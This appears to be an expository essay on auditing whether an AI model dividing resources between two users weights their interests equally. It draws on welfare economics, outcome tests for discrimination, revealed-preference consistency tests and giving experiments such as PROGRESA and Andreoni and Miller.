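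An **outside welfare measure** comes closest to what most people mean by benefit, provided its units mean the same thing for everyone. Giving survey points equal weight favours people whose answers change a lot when their lives change a little. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses as the unit the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Equal weight on this unit would favour people who notice finer differences. Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that both methods rely on comparing different people's perceptions, which remains controversial.

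If benefits are measured by **the assistant's own estimate**, equal weights mean that the assistant gives the same importance to benefits it believes are the same size. This scale helps separate the assistant's beliefs from its priorities, but it favours anyone whose gains the assistant overestimates. If the assistant wrongly believed that computing time did almost nothing for B, it could neglect B and still weight the two users equally.

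An audit also needs a scale that is independent of the assistant's choices. If an auditor counted two benefits as equal whenever the assistant treated them as equal, every assistant would give people equal weight by definition. The philosopher John Broome defended a related view about ethics, that judgements about which benefits count for more help determine how we measure people's good. Nebel, who quotes Broome in an online discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, disagrees and prefers an independent way of comparing people. An audit needs an independent scale even if Broome is right about ethics.

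### Doing without a common scale

Some questions about an allocation can be answered without a common scale. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) shows how to use people's past choices to test whether an allocation could be efficient, meaning that no other division of the same goods would make someone better off and nobody worse off. An auditor could use such a test to detect waste. But giving A all 12 hours and giving B all 12 can both be efficient, so the test can't detect favouritism.

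Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose giving equal weight to people's choices instead of their benefits. In their example with the two groups, 90% of one and 30% of the other want the policy, so the planner adopts it with 60% probability. Rescaling anyone's utility doesn't change this result. However, the rule also ignores how much is at stake for each person. If both children in Dworkin's example wanted the last dose of the drug, the rule would give each a 50% chance, the same as the coin flip he rejected.

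Swap invariance looks more promising, because an auditor can test for it without assigning a number to anyone's welfare. Karni and Weymark note that a condition of this kind forces the weights in a weighted sum to be equal. But the weights are equal only on the scale the rule already uses. An assistant that adds up hours saved is swap invariant, and so is one that adds up fractions of each person's range. If the computer could save either A 1.5 hours or B 1 hour, the first assistant would help A. The second would help B, because 1 hour is 0.2 of B's range and 1.5 hours is only 0.15 of A's.

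The auditor faces the problem of scale again when deciding which features count as circumstances. Suppose an assistant gives equal weight to points on the well-being survey and can finish either A's job, saving A 2 hours, or B's, saving B 1 hour. B is more exhausted, so an hour is worth 4 points to B and 1 point to A. The assistant helps B, who gains 4 points, where A would have gained 2. If the auditor exchanges only the jobs, B would gain 8 points and A would gain 1, so the assistant helps B again and fails the test. If the auditor also exchanges their levels of exhaustion, the assistant helps A and passes.

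To choose between these two swaps, the auditor has to decide whether exhaustion can justify a larger share, and a welfare scale requires the same kind of judgement. The test is most secure when the auditor exchanges everything except the users' names or other features that clearly shouldn't matter, because it then needs no theory of welfare. Experiments that change only a recipient's identity work this way. Even then, passing the test doesn't show that the system gives the users' interests equal weight on any particular scale.

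### What an auditor must declare

An auditor who claims that an assistant gives A and B equal weight must state the scale of benefit, the aggregation rule, and where the scale's numbers come from. If the scale uses each person's range, the auditor must also list the outcomes that set the ends of that range. If the claim is based on swaps, the auditor must list which features were exchanged and which stayed with each person. The auditor should also choose the scale in advance and give reasons for it, because in the example with four scales, choosing freely afterwards would have allowed almost any verdict.

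Some findings don't depend much on the scale. If the assistant were indifferent between saving A 10 hours and saving B 1 hour, the implied weights would favour B on all four scales, by 10 to 1 on hours saved and by 2.5 to 1 even on the welfare survey. To argue that the assistant gives them equal weight, someone would have to claim that an hour is worth ten times as much to B as to A. An auditor can report this tenfold difference without settling which scale is correct, and let readers judge whether it is believable.

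## Does the system favour someone because it cares more, or because it expects more benefit?

Suppose the auditor has settled on a scale of benefit, and the assistant keeps favouring A over B. It may give A more weight, or it may expect A to gain more from the hours. The allocation depends only on the product of weight and expected benefit, so the auditor needs evidence of the expected benefit from outside the allocation to learn the weight.

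*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) addresses this problem in PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households for cash payments. PROGRESA ranked Indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. The paper examines whether the programme favoured Indigenous households or whether they had more to gain.

### Measuring the gains first

The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they met conditions such as regular doctor visits and school attendance. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score that combined income, housing materials, indigenous language and other characteristics.

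Björkegren and colleagues used an experiment from the programme's early years to estimate how much households gained. Officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Because the choice was random, later differences between the two groups are good evidence of what the money did. On average, it raised household consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced the number of days young children were sick, but had little effect on missed school.

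Gains differed greatly between households, which the averages don't show. A model in which the effect of the money could vary with a household's characteristics predicted each household's gain. Indigenous households gained considerably more consumption than others.

The next step was to look for weights that would reconcile these gains with the ranking. The model gives the value of paying household i as

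$$\Delta S_i = w_i\,(\beta_1 g_{i1} + \beta_2 g_{i2} + \beta_3 g_{i3} + 1)$$

The three $g$ terms are the predicted effects on the household's consumption, sickness and schooling, and each $\beta$ is the importance the programme attached to that effect. The 1 is a fixed value for receiving the money, whatever its measured effects. The weight $w_i$ can depend on whether the household is indigenous, its income and size, and the age and education of its head. Households with a higher $\Delta S_i$ should rank higher, apart from random errors. The estimated weights and $\beta$s are the ones that make the actual ranking of 7,767 households most probable.

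A household can rank higher than another even if the system gives it less weight. The authors measured consumption on a logarithmic scale and estimated $\beta_1$ at about 6. If a hypothetical indigenous household would gain 0.25 on that scale and another household 0.10, with no other effects, the terms in brackets are 2.5 and 1.6. The indigenous household would still rank higher with a weight of 0.84 against the other's 1, because 0.84 times 2.5 is 2.1.

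If we ignore differences in gains, the ranking implies that the programme gave indigenous households 1.83 times the weight of comparable households. Including the gains lowers the figure to 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.96. If the programme had weighted all households equally and valued the effects of the money in the same way, it would have given indigenous households even higher priority. An observer who looked only at the ranking would have mistaken that change for increased favouritism.

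### How much the PROGRESA result can bear

An earlier draft concluded that the programme gave indigenous households a lower weight. The published abstract claims only that it did not give them a higher one. This caution seems right, because the implied weight slightly favours indigenous households if the model measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if it uses only who was eligible and not the full ranking. In both cases the advantage is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. So the study gives good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority indigenous households received, but weaker evidence that the programme gave them a lower weight.

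The result also depends on which benefits the model includes. It treats any effect outside the three measured outcomes as either zero or of no value to the programme. Leaving out consumption returned the weights to roughly what the ranking alone implied. Similarly, an auditor who measured only how quickly an assistant finished people's jobs could mistake its attempt to spare B a sleepless night for greater concern for B.

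Some characteristics must also affect a household's gain without affecting its weight. Otherwise, weights alone could explain any ranking, whatever the estimated gains. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that officials had no preference about fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, although these details help predict the gain. Two households that differ only in these details have the same weight, so a difference in their ranks reflects the value the programme placed on the gains.

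That assumption could be wrong. Officials might care about how needy a household is, which the investigator might not be able to measure directly. If the excluded details are correlated with need, the investigator might wrongly conclude that the officials valued everyone equally and merely cared about their consumption. If a programme is biased by race and the investigator leaves race out, the bias could appear as a preference for some level of income. An investigator who can't defend excluding any characteristic can instead fix the importance of each outcome in advance and estimate only the weights.

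The required experimental evidence may be easier to get for an AI system than it was in Mexico, because an auditor can often write the cases and decide what each person stands to gain. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), by the same authors, suggests that outside groups could run these "value audits" without a policymaker's permission. Outside groups could also audit an assistant this way if the public could see its allocations and somebody had measured the benefits.

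### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists draw a similar distinction between two reasons for treating groups differently, which the Computing Community Consortium's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) illustrates with lending and hiring decisions. In taste-based discrimination, a person's group directly affects the decision-maker's preferences, as when an employer dislikes working with women. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker has no such preference but uses the group to predict something else, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan.

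An assistant that shows taste-based discrimination against B gives B's benefit less weight, while one that shows statistical discrimination estimates that B will benefit less. B may lose the same number of hours either way, and statistical discrimination is not automatically acceptable. US law permits some forms of it, but the decision-maker has to show that decisions based only on other information would be worse. Better information about B should reduce statistical discrimination, but it gives an assistant no reason to change the weight it puts on B's benefit.

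Different approval rates don't prove that a lender discriminates between groups, because the groups may differ in ways that the lender can see and the investigator can't. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of the lender's decisions instead, a method called an *outcome test*. *On Outcome Tests of Bias* quotes his insight that a biased decision-maker "must act as if he were willing to pay something" for the bias. A lender who dislikes a group will turn away some of its members who would have been profitable, so those who do get loans will be unusually safe borrowers and should repay more often than borrowers from other groups.

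### Why average outcomes mislead

The outcome test has a flaw that Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, describe. Bias affects the decision-maker's standard, the lowest chance of repayment that will get someone a loan. The test, however, compares the average borrower in each group, and that average also depends on how many applicants are far above the standard. Here is an invented example with 100 applicants in each group:

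| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 20 |
| 75% | 20 | 60 |
| 55% | 20 | 20 |

A lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment from everyone will approve 80 people in each group. Of these, 72 should repay in group 1 (90%) and 64 in group 2 (80%). The outcome test suggests that the lender was harder on group 1, although it held everyone to the same standard.

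Now suppose the lender does favour group 1, and requires only a 50% chance of repayment from its members while still requiring 70% from group 2. It approves everyone in group 1, and 83 of the 100 should repay. Group 2's repayment rate is still 80%. Group 2 faced a stricter standard, but the outcome test still suggests that the lender was harder on group 1.

Comparing the *marginal* borrowers in each group, those the lender only just approved, can reveal whether the lender used the same standard for both. When it did, the riskiest borrowers in both groups had a 75% chance of repaying. When it favoured group 1, the riskiest borrowers had a 55% chance in group 1 and a 75% chance in group 2. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* examines tests that compare people of different races for whom the decision-maker was equally undecided. These tests can show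 that the decision-maker wasn't ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome, even if the investigator doesn't know what information the decision-maker had.

The outcome in a loan decision is usually the lender's profit, while in the computing example it is the benefit to A or B, but the same argument applies. If the assistant maximises the sum of weighted benefits and can divide the time freely, the last minute it gives each user must add the same weighted benefit. Suppose A gains an average of 5 units an hour and B gains 2, because A's job included one very urgent task. If another hour would now add 1 unit for either user, the division is consistent with equal weights. An auditor who compared only the averages might have concluded that the assistant was neglecting A.

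Finding the marginal cases can be hard because the auditor has to know which decisions were close, what an unbiased system would have been trying to achieve, what limits it faced and what it should have known at the time.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

Close decisions are easier to find when the decision-maker is uncertain. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no choice without knowing which answer is correct, such as whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms of a dangerous disease but no test result.

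Let $q$ be the probability that the traveller is infected. Quarantining someone healthy has a loss of $c$, and releasing someone infected has a loss of $1-c$. The expected loss is $(1-q)c$ for quarantine and $q(1-c)$ for release, so quarantine is better whenever $q$ is greater than $c$. An observer who knows the probabilities can therefore infer $c$ from the probability at which the decisions change from release to quarantine.

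Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions this takes. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure no greater than $\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738.

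They also prove that no number of decisions is enough if the correct answer is always obvious. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so letting that traveller go reveals nothing about how someone balances freedom against public health.

The same method can test for unequal treatment. An investigator could estimate $c$ separately for a doctor's patients with and without insurance, and a difference would mean the doctor weighs mistakes differently for the two groups. Estimating the standards directly avoids the problem with average outcomes.

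Suppose the assistant has one hour left to allocate, and either A's job or B's will fail without it. The assistant doesn't know which job is at risk, and either user would lose 10 units if their job failed. If it weighs their losses equally, it should give A the hour whenever A's job is more likely to be the one at risk. If it gives A the hour only when A's job is more than 80% likely to be the one at risk, it is treating a loss to B as four times as important as the same loss to A.

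This conclusion requires the auditor to know the probabilities, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that investigators rarely do in practice. They allow for some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who considers only blood pressure and heart rate. If the investigator knows which information the doctor uses, the method works almost as before. If not, it may still work under further conditions, but it can need many more decisions. A more basic problem is that the assistant and the auditor may disagree about the odds. If the auditor puts the risk to A's job at 80% and the assistant puts it at 50%, an assistant that weights A and B equally would appear to favour B.

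### What the assistant believes

To infer the assistant's concern, an auditor needs the benefits the assistant expected when it made the choice. Suppose it can give the computer to only one user for the night. It expects A to gain 10 units and B to gain 4, so it chooses A. A does gain 10, but B would have gained 20. From the actual benefits, the auditor would conclude that A's weight was at least twice B's. The assistant's estimates support only the conclusion that A's weight was at least 0.4 times B's, which is consistent with equal concern.

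Björkegren and colleagues note that their study has the same limitation. The values implied by a policy may differ from the policymaker's own if the policymaker had different beliefs about its effects. PROGRESA's officials built their score to identify poor households, not to predict how much each would gain. The estimated weights are therefore the ones that would justify the ranking to someone who knew the gains, and the officials may never have held them.

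A false belief can still be a serious fault. If the assistant systematically underestimates what people like B would gain, they will keep losing hours even if the weights are equal. Correcting the estimates should solve the problem if the weights are equal, but it won't if they aren't. An auditor has several ways to find out what the assistant believes, each with its own weakness.

The simplest method is to **ask for forecasts separately**. In a new conversation, the auditor describes B's job and asks how many hours of work the computer would save, without mentioning any allocation. The auditor does the same for A, then uses the forecasts as the benefits when estimating the weights. The auditor keeps the questions apart because an assistant that has already chosen A may produce a forecast that justifies the choice. Asking for hours is better than asking for a score out of 10 because somebody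 can later check the hours against what happened.

The assistant might not use these forecasts when it allocates time. The auditor can test this by changing a relevant fact, such as the size of B's job. If the forecast doubles but B's share never changes, the forecast probably doesn't reflect what determines the allocation. Even if both change together, the assistant could be using a different estimate that responds to the same facts.

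The auditor could instead **state the benefits in the task**, for example by telling the assistant that the night would save A 3 hours and B 5 hours. If the assistant accepts these figures, it doesn't need to forecast the benefits itself. But it may doubt the figures or consider benefits they leave out. If A is a surgeon, the assistant may expect A's saved hours to help patients as well. Even a name can suggest such differences. To rule them out, the auditor has to say what the figures include and check that the assistant has understood. The assistant may also behave differently in everyday use, when nobody supplies the numbers.

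A third approach is to **supply decisive information** and see whether the preference disappears. Suppose the assistant knows that jobs like A's usually save 6 hours and jobs like B's usually save 4. Each user claims their job will save 8. If the assistant averages each claim with the usual figure, it will expect 7 hours for A and 6 for B, and choose A. The auditor then provides reliable test runs showing that each job would save exactly 8 hours. These results make the usual figures irrelevant, so an assistant that relied on them should become indifferent.

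If the assistant still chooses A, it might be favouring A or breaking a tie. Raising B's verified saving to 10 hours removes the tie. An assistant that accepts the results, sums weighted benefits and still chooses A must give A at least 1.25 times B's weight. But if the assistant only partly trusts the test runs, its earlier expectations will still affect the choice, so a preference for A that shrinks without disappearing is hard to interpret.

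Making the benefits certain can help reveal an assistant's preferences here, even though Laidlaw and Russell found that certainty hides a decision-maker's preferences. In their setting, certainty leaves one answer that everybody would consider correct. When A and B both want the computer, their interests still conflict even if the assistant knows exactly what each would gain. The auditor should therefore make the benefits certain while keeping the choice difficult. If A would gain 10 hours and B nothing, any assistant that gave A some weight would choose A, so the choice would not show whether it cared about them equally.

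### When the auditor knows less than the assistant

An assistant may have read the users' messages, calendars and past results, while the auditor sees only a short description of each job and the final allocation. Apparent favouritism might then be a good response to facts the auditor could not see.

Deb and Renou (2021) show that an investigator can sometimes detect unequal treatment without seeing the information at all, by comparing two decision-makers who share it. In their example, two employers read the same applications from three men and three women, and the investigator sees only whom they invite to interview:

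| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Invited | Invited |
| Man 2 | Invited | Rejected |
| Man 3 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Woman 1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Woman 2 | Rejected | Invited |
| Woman 3 | Invited | Invited |

Each employer invites anyone whose chance of being a productive worker is above that employer's threshold. Only Employer 1 invites Man 2, so Employer 1 must have the lower threshold. But only Employer 2 invites Woman 2, which would mean that Employer 2 has the lower threshold. If the employers agree about the applicants' chances, at least one of them must be using different thresholds for men and women.

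Deb and Renou prove that this kind of opposite disagreement is the only pattern that can rule out fixed thresholds and shared beliefs. The test doesn't identify which employer is responsible, and it would find nothing if both favoured men to the same degree.

An auditor could give two AI models the same files about A, B and other users and compare their decisions. But the test requires the models to share beliefs as well as information, and two models can disagree about who would benefit even after reading the same file. Deb and Renou show that any pattern of choices is possible if each decision-maker can have unrestricted private information. A contradiction between two models would therefore be a reason to ask for their forecasts, but would not by itself show that either had unequal weights.

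Another option is to examine totals. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, model a designer who lets an AI system decide which patients to treat. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group and can check what proportion of each group the system treats, but can't tell which patients the treatment would help. Suppose the treatment helps half the patients in a group and harms the other half, and the designer tells the system to treat 50%. A system with full information could treat exactly the patients who would benefit if it had the right goal, or exactly those who would be harmed if it had the opposite goal, and the totals would be identical.

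Fudenberg and Liang's designer limits the damage a system can do by controlling the treatment rate and restricting the information the system receives, without trying to infer the system's objective. These limits also reduce the good that a system with a good objective can do. A and B could have equal totals at the end of a month even if most of B's hours came on nights when B had nothing useful to run.

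If the auditor is allowed to intervene, an experiment like the one in Mexico could fill part of this gap. On nights when the assistant considered the choice close, the auditor could flip a coin to decide who got the computer, then measure what each user gained. After enough nights, the results would show whether time for B did more good than time for A on those nights. If so, the auditor would still have to compare the results with the assistant's forecasts to find out whether the assistant had underestimated B's benefit or given it less weight.

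## Which allocation data would narrow down the weights?

An auditor who knows exactly what A and B would gain must still estimate how the assistant weights the two users and how much total benefit it will give up for a more even result. A single division isn't enough to estimate both. The auditor can separate them by varying how much computer time it takes to help each user and recording how the division changes.

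### Varying the cost of helping each user

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ now stand for the users' benefits, measured in hours of their own work saved, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the computer time it takes to save each of them one hour. Economists often describe a decision-maker's ranking of such outcomes with this formula:

$$W = \left[\alpha\,x_A^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,x_B^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is A's share of the total weight, so weights of 2:1 make $\alpha$ two thirds. $\rho$ sets the inequality aversion. When $\rho$ is 1, the formula adds up weighted benefits. When $\rho$ is ½, it works like the square-root rule, and as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest benefit matters. The formula applies the weights after raising the benefits to a power, whereas an earlier example doubled B's benefit before taking the root. Equal weights are the same under both conventions,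 but unequal weights have different values, so the auditor has to say which convention they use.

At the best division, another minute of computer time must raise W by the same amount whichever user gets it. That condition gives

$$\frac{x_A}{x_B} = \left[\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_B}{p_A}\right]^{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The exponent $\sigma$ measures how sharply the assistant shifts benefit towards people who take fewer resources to help. An assistant with a low $\sigma$ is strongly averse to inequality and keeps the ratio of benefits nearly constant, whatever resources each person requires.

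Suppose two assistants each have 12 hours of computer time, and both save A 8 hours and B 4 when saving an hour takes the same amount of computer time for A as for B. The first has weights of 2:1 and a $\sigma$ of 1, and the second has weights of 4:1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5.

| | Weights 2:1, σ = 1 | Weights 4:1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, A:B, at equal costs | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Benefits, A:B, when A's cost doubles | 1:1 | 1.41:1 |
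| Computer time for A and B when A's cost doubles | 8 and 4 hours | 8.9 and 3.1 hours |
| Benefits, A:B, when A's cost quadruples | 1:2 | 1:1 |

Doubling A's cost divides the ratio of benefits by $2^\sigma$. The first assistant's ratio halves, so its $\sigma$ is 1. The second's falls by a factor of 1.41, so its $\sigma$ is 0.5. The auditor can then calculate the weights from the 2:1 division at equal costs.

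The third row shows why the auditor should record benefits as well as computer time. The first assistant still divides the time 8–4, so it seems to ignore the change in how much time a benefit requires. The second gives A even more time than before, which looks like growing favouritism, but the extra time is there to limit the fall in A's benefit.

The auditor can also find the ratio of weights more quickly by increasing the resources A needs per unit of benefit until both users receive the same benefit. At that point, the ratio of A's need to B's equals the ratio of A's weight to B's. The first assistant gives equal benefits when A needs twice as much as B, and the second when A needs four times as much. This method works for any rule that puts both benefits through the same curve before weighting and adding them, because the curve is equally steep for both users when their benefits are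 equal. It fails for an assistant that maximises only the lowest benefit, because that assistant equalises the benefits however much A needs.

### Testing for consistency first

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied costs in this way to study generosity. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide sets of 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous partner. A token was worth 1 to 4 points to whoever received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. One menu offered 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Most students faced 8 menus, and the 34 in the last session faced 11. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision per student, so any decision could cost the student real money.

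Before fitting any weights, Andreoni and Miller used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether a stable ranking of outcomes could explain each student's choices. Someone who chooses one division when another was affordable reveals that they like the first at least as much. These comparisons can form chains, from a first division to a second and from the second to a third. Under GARP, if a chain leads from division X to division Y, the person must never choose Y when X would have cost less than the whole budget. Choices from menus like these satisfy GARP exactly when they could have come from a ranking in which more for either person is better.

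An assistant can fail this test while treating its users symmetrically. Suppose saving A an hour of work takes 1 hour of computer time, saving B an hour takes 2, and the assistant uses its 12 hours of computer time to save A 2 hours and B 5. The next night the times are reversed, and it saves A 5 hours and B 2. On each night, the other night's division would have taken only 9 of the 12 hours. The assistant swaps the users' shares when their circumstances swap, but no weights and no degree of inequality aversion can explain both choices.

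A common measure of how badly someone fails is the largest fraction to which all the budgets could be shrunk without leaving any contradictions. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, and perfect consistency scores 1. Eighteen of Andreoni and Miller's students violated GARP or a related axiom, but only 3 scored below 0.95. Random choices would have violated the axioms 78% of the time with 8 menus and 95% of the time with 11. Passing on 8 menus is therefore useful evidence of consistency, although about a fifth of random choosers would also pass.

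More menus make the test much harder to pass by luck. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 76 Berkeley students make 50 choices each by clicking on a graph of the possible payoffs. They also simulated 25,000 random choosers, all of whom violated GARP, with an average consistency score of 0.60. With only 8 menus, random choosers averaged 0.91. Among the students, 54 scored above 0.90. Only 8 had no violations, and all 8 had kept everything every time. The paper fits weights only for the 45 students who scored at least 0.80 and had not kept almost everything.

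An assistant can pass the consistency test without being fair. The eight perfectly selfish students passed it, and so would an assistant that gave all the time to A on every menu. The test is meant to keep an auditor from fitting weights to choices that no weights explain.

The auditor also needs to keep the wording and the kinds of options the same across menus. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which people's choices depended on more than who got what. In one, people with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5, and gifts peaked at $2.50. When the experimenter added an option to take $1 from the other person, the peak moved to zero, although only 20% of people took the dollar. In another, people were more likely to choose an equal division when the instructions labelled it "more fair". If the wording varied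 along with the costs, an auditor could mistake its effect for a change in weights.

### What the giving experiments found

Of Andreoni and Miller's students, 40 kept everything, 25 made the two payoffs exactly equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points for it. The researchers grouped the rest by the pattern their choices most resembled, then estimated one set of weights for each group.

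| Group | Weight on self : other | σ | Own payoff : partner's payoff at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to keeping everything | 3.1:1 | 2.6 | 20:1 |
| Closest to equal payoffs | 1.9:1 | 0.74 | 1.6:1 |
| Closest to the highest total | 1.4:1 | 3.0 | 2.5:1 |

In equal-cost divisions, the students whose choices came closest to maximizing the total payoff look more selfish than those whose choices came closest to equalizing payoffs. But by the estimated weights, the equal-payoff group cared more about their own money, and gave more away only because they disliked inequality so much. These weights are averages over students who differed from one another, so they shouldn't be read as any one student's weights, but they do show that the problem with equal-cost divisions arises in real data.

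Fisman and colleagues collected enough choices from each student to estimate that student's weights separately. One student had an $\alpha$ of 0.66 and a $\rho$ of −5.37, which means weights of about 1.9:1 in the student's own favour and a $\sigma$ of only 0.16. When keeping and giving cost the same, the formula predicts that this student would keep only 1.11 times as much as the partner received. Strong inequality aversion can make allocations almost equal even when the weights are very unequal. It also makes the weights hard to estimate, because with the same $\sigma$, a ratio of 1.05 instead of 1.11 would imply weights of only 1.4:1.

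These students all divided money between themselves and someone else. An assistant that divides computer time between A and B has no share of its own, so it is more like a person choosing between two strangers. The published version (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) added three-person menus to study such choices. A related paper by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, reports that some people mostly raised the strangers' total and others mostly helped the worse-off one. People who favoured equality between themselves and others also tended to favour it between the strangers.

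### Switch points for goods that can't be divided

If one user must get the computer for the whole night, a single choice sets only a limit on the weights, but a series of choices can narrow the range. Suppose B would always gain 10 hours, and the auditor varies what A would gain. The assistant chooses B when A would gain 4 hours and A when A would gain 6. If it sums weighted benefits, A's weight must be between about 1.7 (10/6) and 2.5 (10/4) times B's. Offering A 5 hours next would narrow the range further around the *switch point*, the ratio of benefits at which the assistant changes from favouring one user to favouring the other.

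A switch point narrows down the weights more when the options are closer together. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 11 students gave each token to whoever valued it more, as someone who weighted themselves and their partner equally would. Their choices on the unequal menus fit any weights from 1:2 to 2:1, because even the nearest of those menus had tokens worth twice as much to one person as to the other. When the tokens were worth the same to both, six of these students kept them all, which could mean that they weighted themselves 1.5:1 over their partners or that they weighted both equally and broke the tie in their own favor.

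Inequality aversion also affects switch points. If A and B start from zero, an assistant that weights them 4:1 and sums their benefits switches when A would gain 2.5 hours and B 10. An assistant that weights them 2:1 and sums the square roots of their benefits switches at the same point, because twice the square root of 2.5 equals the square root of 10.

The auditor can tell these assistants apart by changing where the users start. If both users have already saved 100 hours, the square-root curve is almost straight over the next 10. The assistant with weights of 2:1 then switches when A would gain about 4.9 hours, close to half of B's 10, while the summing assistant still switches at 2.5 hours.

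Even without this second experiment, the switch point shows whom the assistant favours. If A and B start at the same level and the assistant gives their benefits equal weight, it should switch when their gains are equal, whatever its inequality aversion. If it switches at any other ratio, it gives one user more weight, provided it believes the stated gains.

### Swapping roles across many menus

The auditor can test for swap invariance without relying on any formula by running each menu twice. In the second run, A and B swap everything except their names, including their costs, starting points and deadlines.

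Several of Andreoni and Miller's menus form mirrored pairs of this kind. In one pair, students divided 40 tokens that were worth 3 points each to one person and 1 to the other. When the tokens were worth more to the students, they kept 96 points on average and their partners got 8. If the students had given their partners equal weight, they would have kept 8 points and given their partners 96 when the values were reversed. Instead, they kept about 27 and gave their partners about 38, which shows that they favoured themselves without any need to estimate $\sigma$.

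One pair of menus is not enough, because unequal weights don't affect every allocation. When there is enough time to finish both jobs, even an assistant with weights of 100:1 will allocate as if the weights were equal. The auditor should therefore include menus where time is scarce, and some of these should give the users close claims. If one user stands to gain twice as much as the other, a summing assistant with weights of 1.1:1 will make the same choice as one with equal weights. The auditor should also vary who comes first in the request, so that a habit of serving the first-named user isn't mistaken for favouritism towards A.

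Role swaps are less useful for measuring the size of any favouritism. For each pair of menus, the auditor can multiply the two ratios of A's benefit to B's. The product is 1 for a symmetric assistant, and under the cost formula it equals the ratio of weights raised to the power $2\sigma$. The two assistants in the first table have weights of 2:1 and 4:1, but the product is 4 for both. The auditor would know that each favours A but would need the cost experiments to find out how much.

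### Telling an equal split from equal concern

An assistant that always splits the time evenly passes every role swap, and varying the costs may not expose it either. The formula also gives each user 6 hours, whatever the costs, if the weights are equal and $\sigma$ is 1, which corresponds to adding the logarithms of the benefits. So the auditor would conclude that the assistant has equal weights and moderate inequality aversion, when it may never have considered the benefits.

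Varying the cost of giving separates the even split from other rules. In the usual giving experiment, where each dollar given costs the giver a dollar, gifts cluster at nothing and at half the total, as Capraro and colleagues note. People who give half may be splitting the money evenly or equalising the payoffs. In Andreoni and Miller's menu with 60 tokens worth twice as much to the partner as to the giver, someone splitting the tokens evenly would pass on 30, leaving payoffs of 30 and 60 points. Someone equalising the payoffs would pass on 20, leaving both people with 40.

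To separate the even split from the logarithmic rule as well, the auditor needs to change something other than cost:

| Change to the 12-hour case | Even split of time | Equal weights, adding logarithms of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost doubles | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| A starts with 4 hours already saved | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 |
| B's job can use only 2 hours | 6 and 6, with 4 hours idle | 10 and 2 |

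Another case has two jobs that each achieve nothing with less than 8 hours of computer time. An even split finishes neither, while an assistant that sums benefits will finish one. Over several nights, that assistant could still divide the time evenly by alternating between the users. An assistant that responds to these cases must be taking some account of benefits, but it could still weight the users' benefits unequally, so the auditor should also run the cases with the users' roles swapped.

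### When a test finds no difference

Suppose an assistant chooses A in 53 of 100 contests where A and B have the same amount to gain. The difference from 50 is not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish equal weights, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 63%, which is consistent with substantial favouritism.

To turn these percentages into weights, the auditor needs a model of how consistently the assistant chooses. In a common one, the probability of choosing A is

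$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{w_A\,g_A}{w_B\,g_B}\right)}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gains and $s$ is the choice noise. With little noise, the assistant almost always picks the larger weighted gain. With a lot, it is close to tossing a coin. If $s$ is 0.5, the interval from 43% to 63% corresponds to anything from a weight for A about 13% below B's to one about 30% above it.

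Detecting slight favouritism takes many choices when the assistant's choices are noisy. With weights of 1.1:1 and noise of 0.5, the assistant chooses A in 54.75% of even contests. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the 5% significance level needs about 870 independent choices. If the noise were only 0.1, the assistant would choose A 72% of the time and about 40 choices would be enough.

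Contests in which A and B stand to gain equally can't measure the noise, however. An assistant with weights of 1.21:1 and noise of 1 would choose A 54.75% of the time, and so would one with weights of 1.1:1 and less noise. The auditor can separate the two possibilities with uneven contests. If A stands to gain 1.5 times as much as B, the assistant with weights of 1.1:1 should choose A 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the assistant with weights of 1.21:1.

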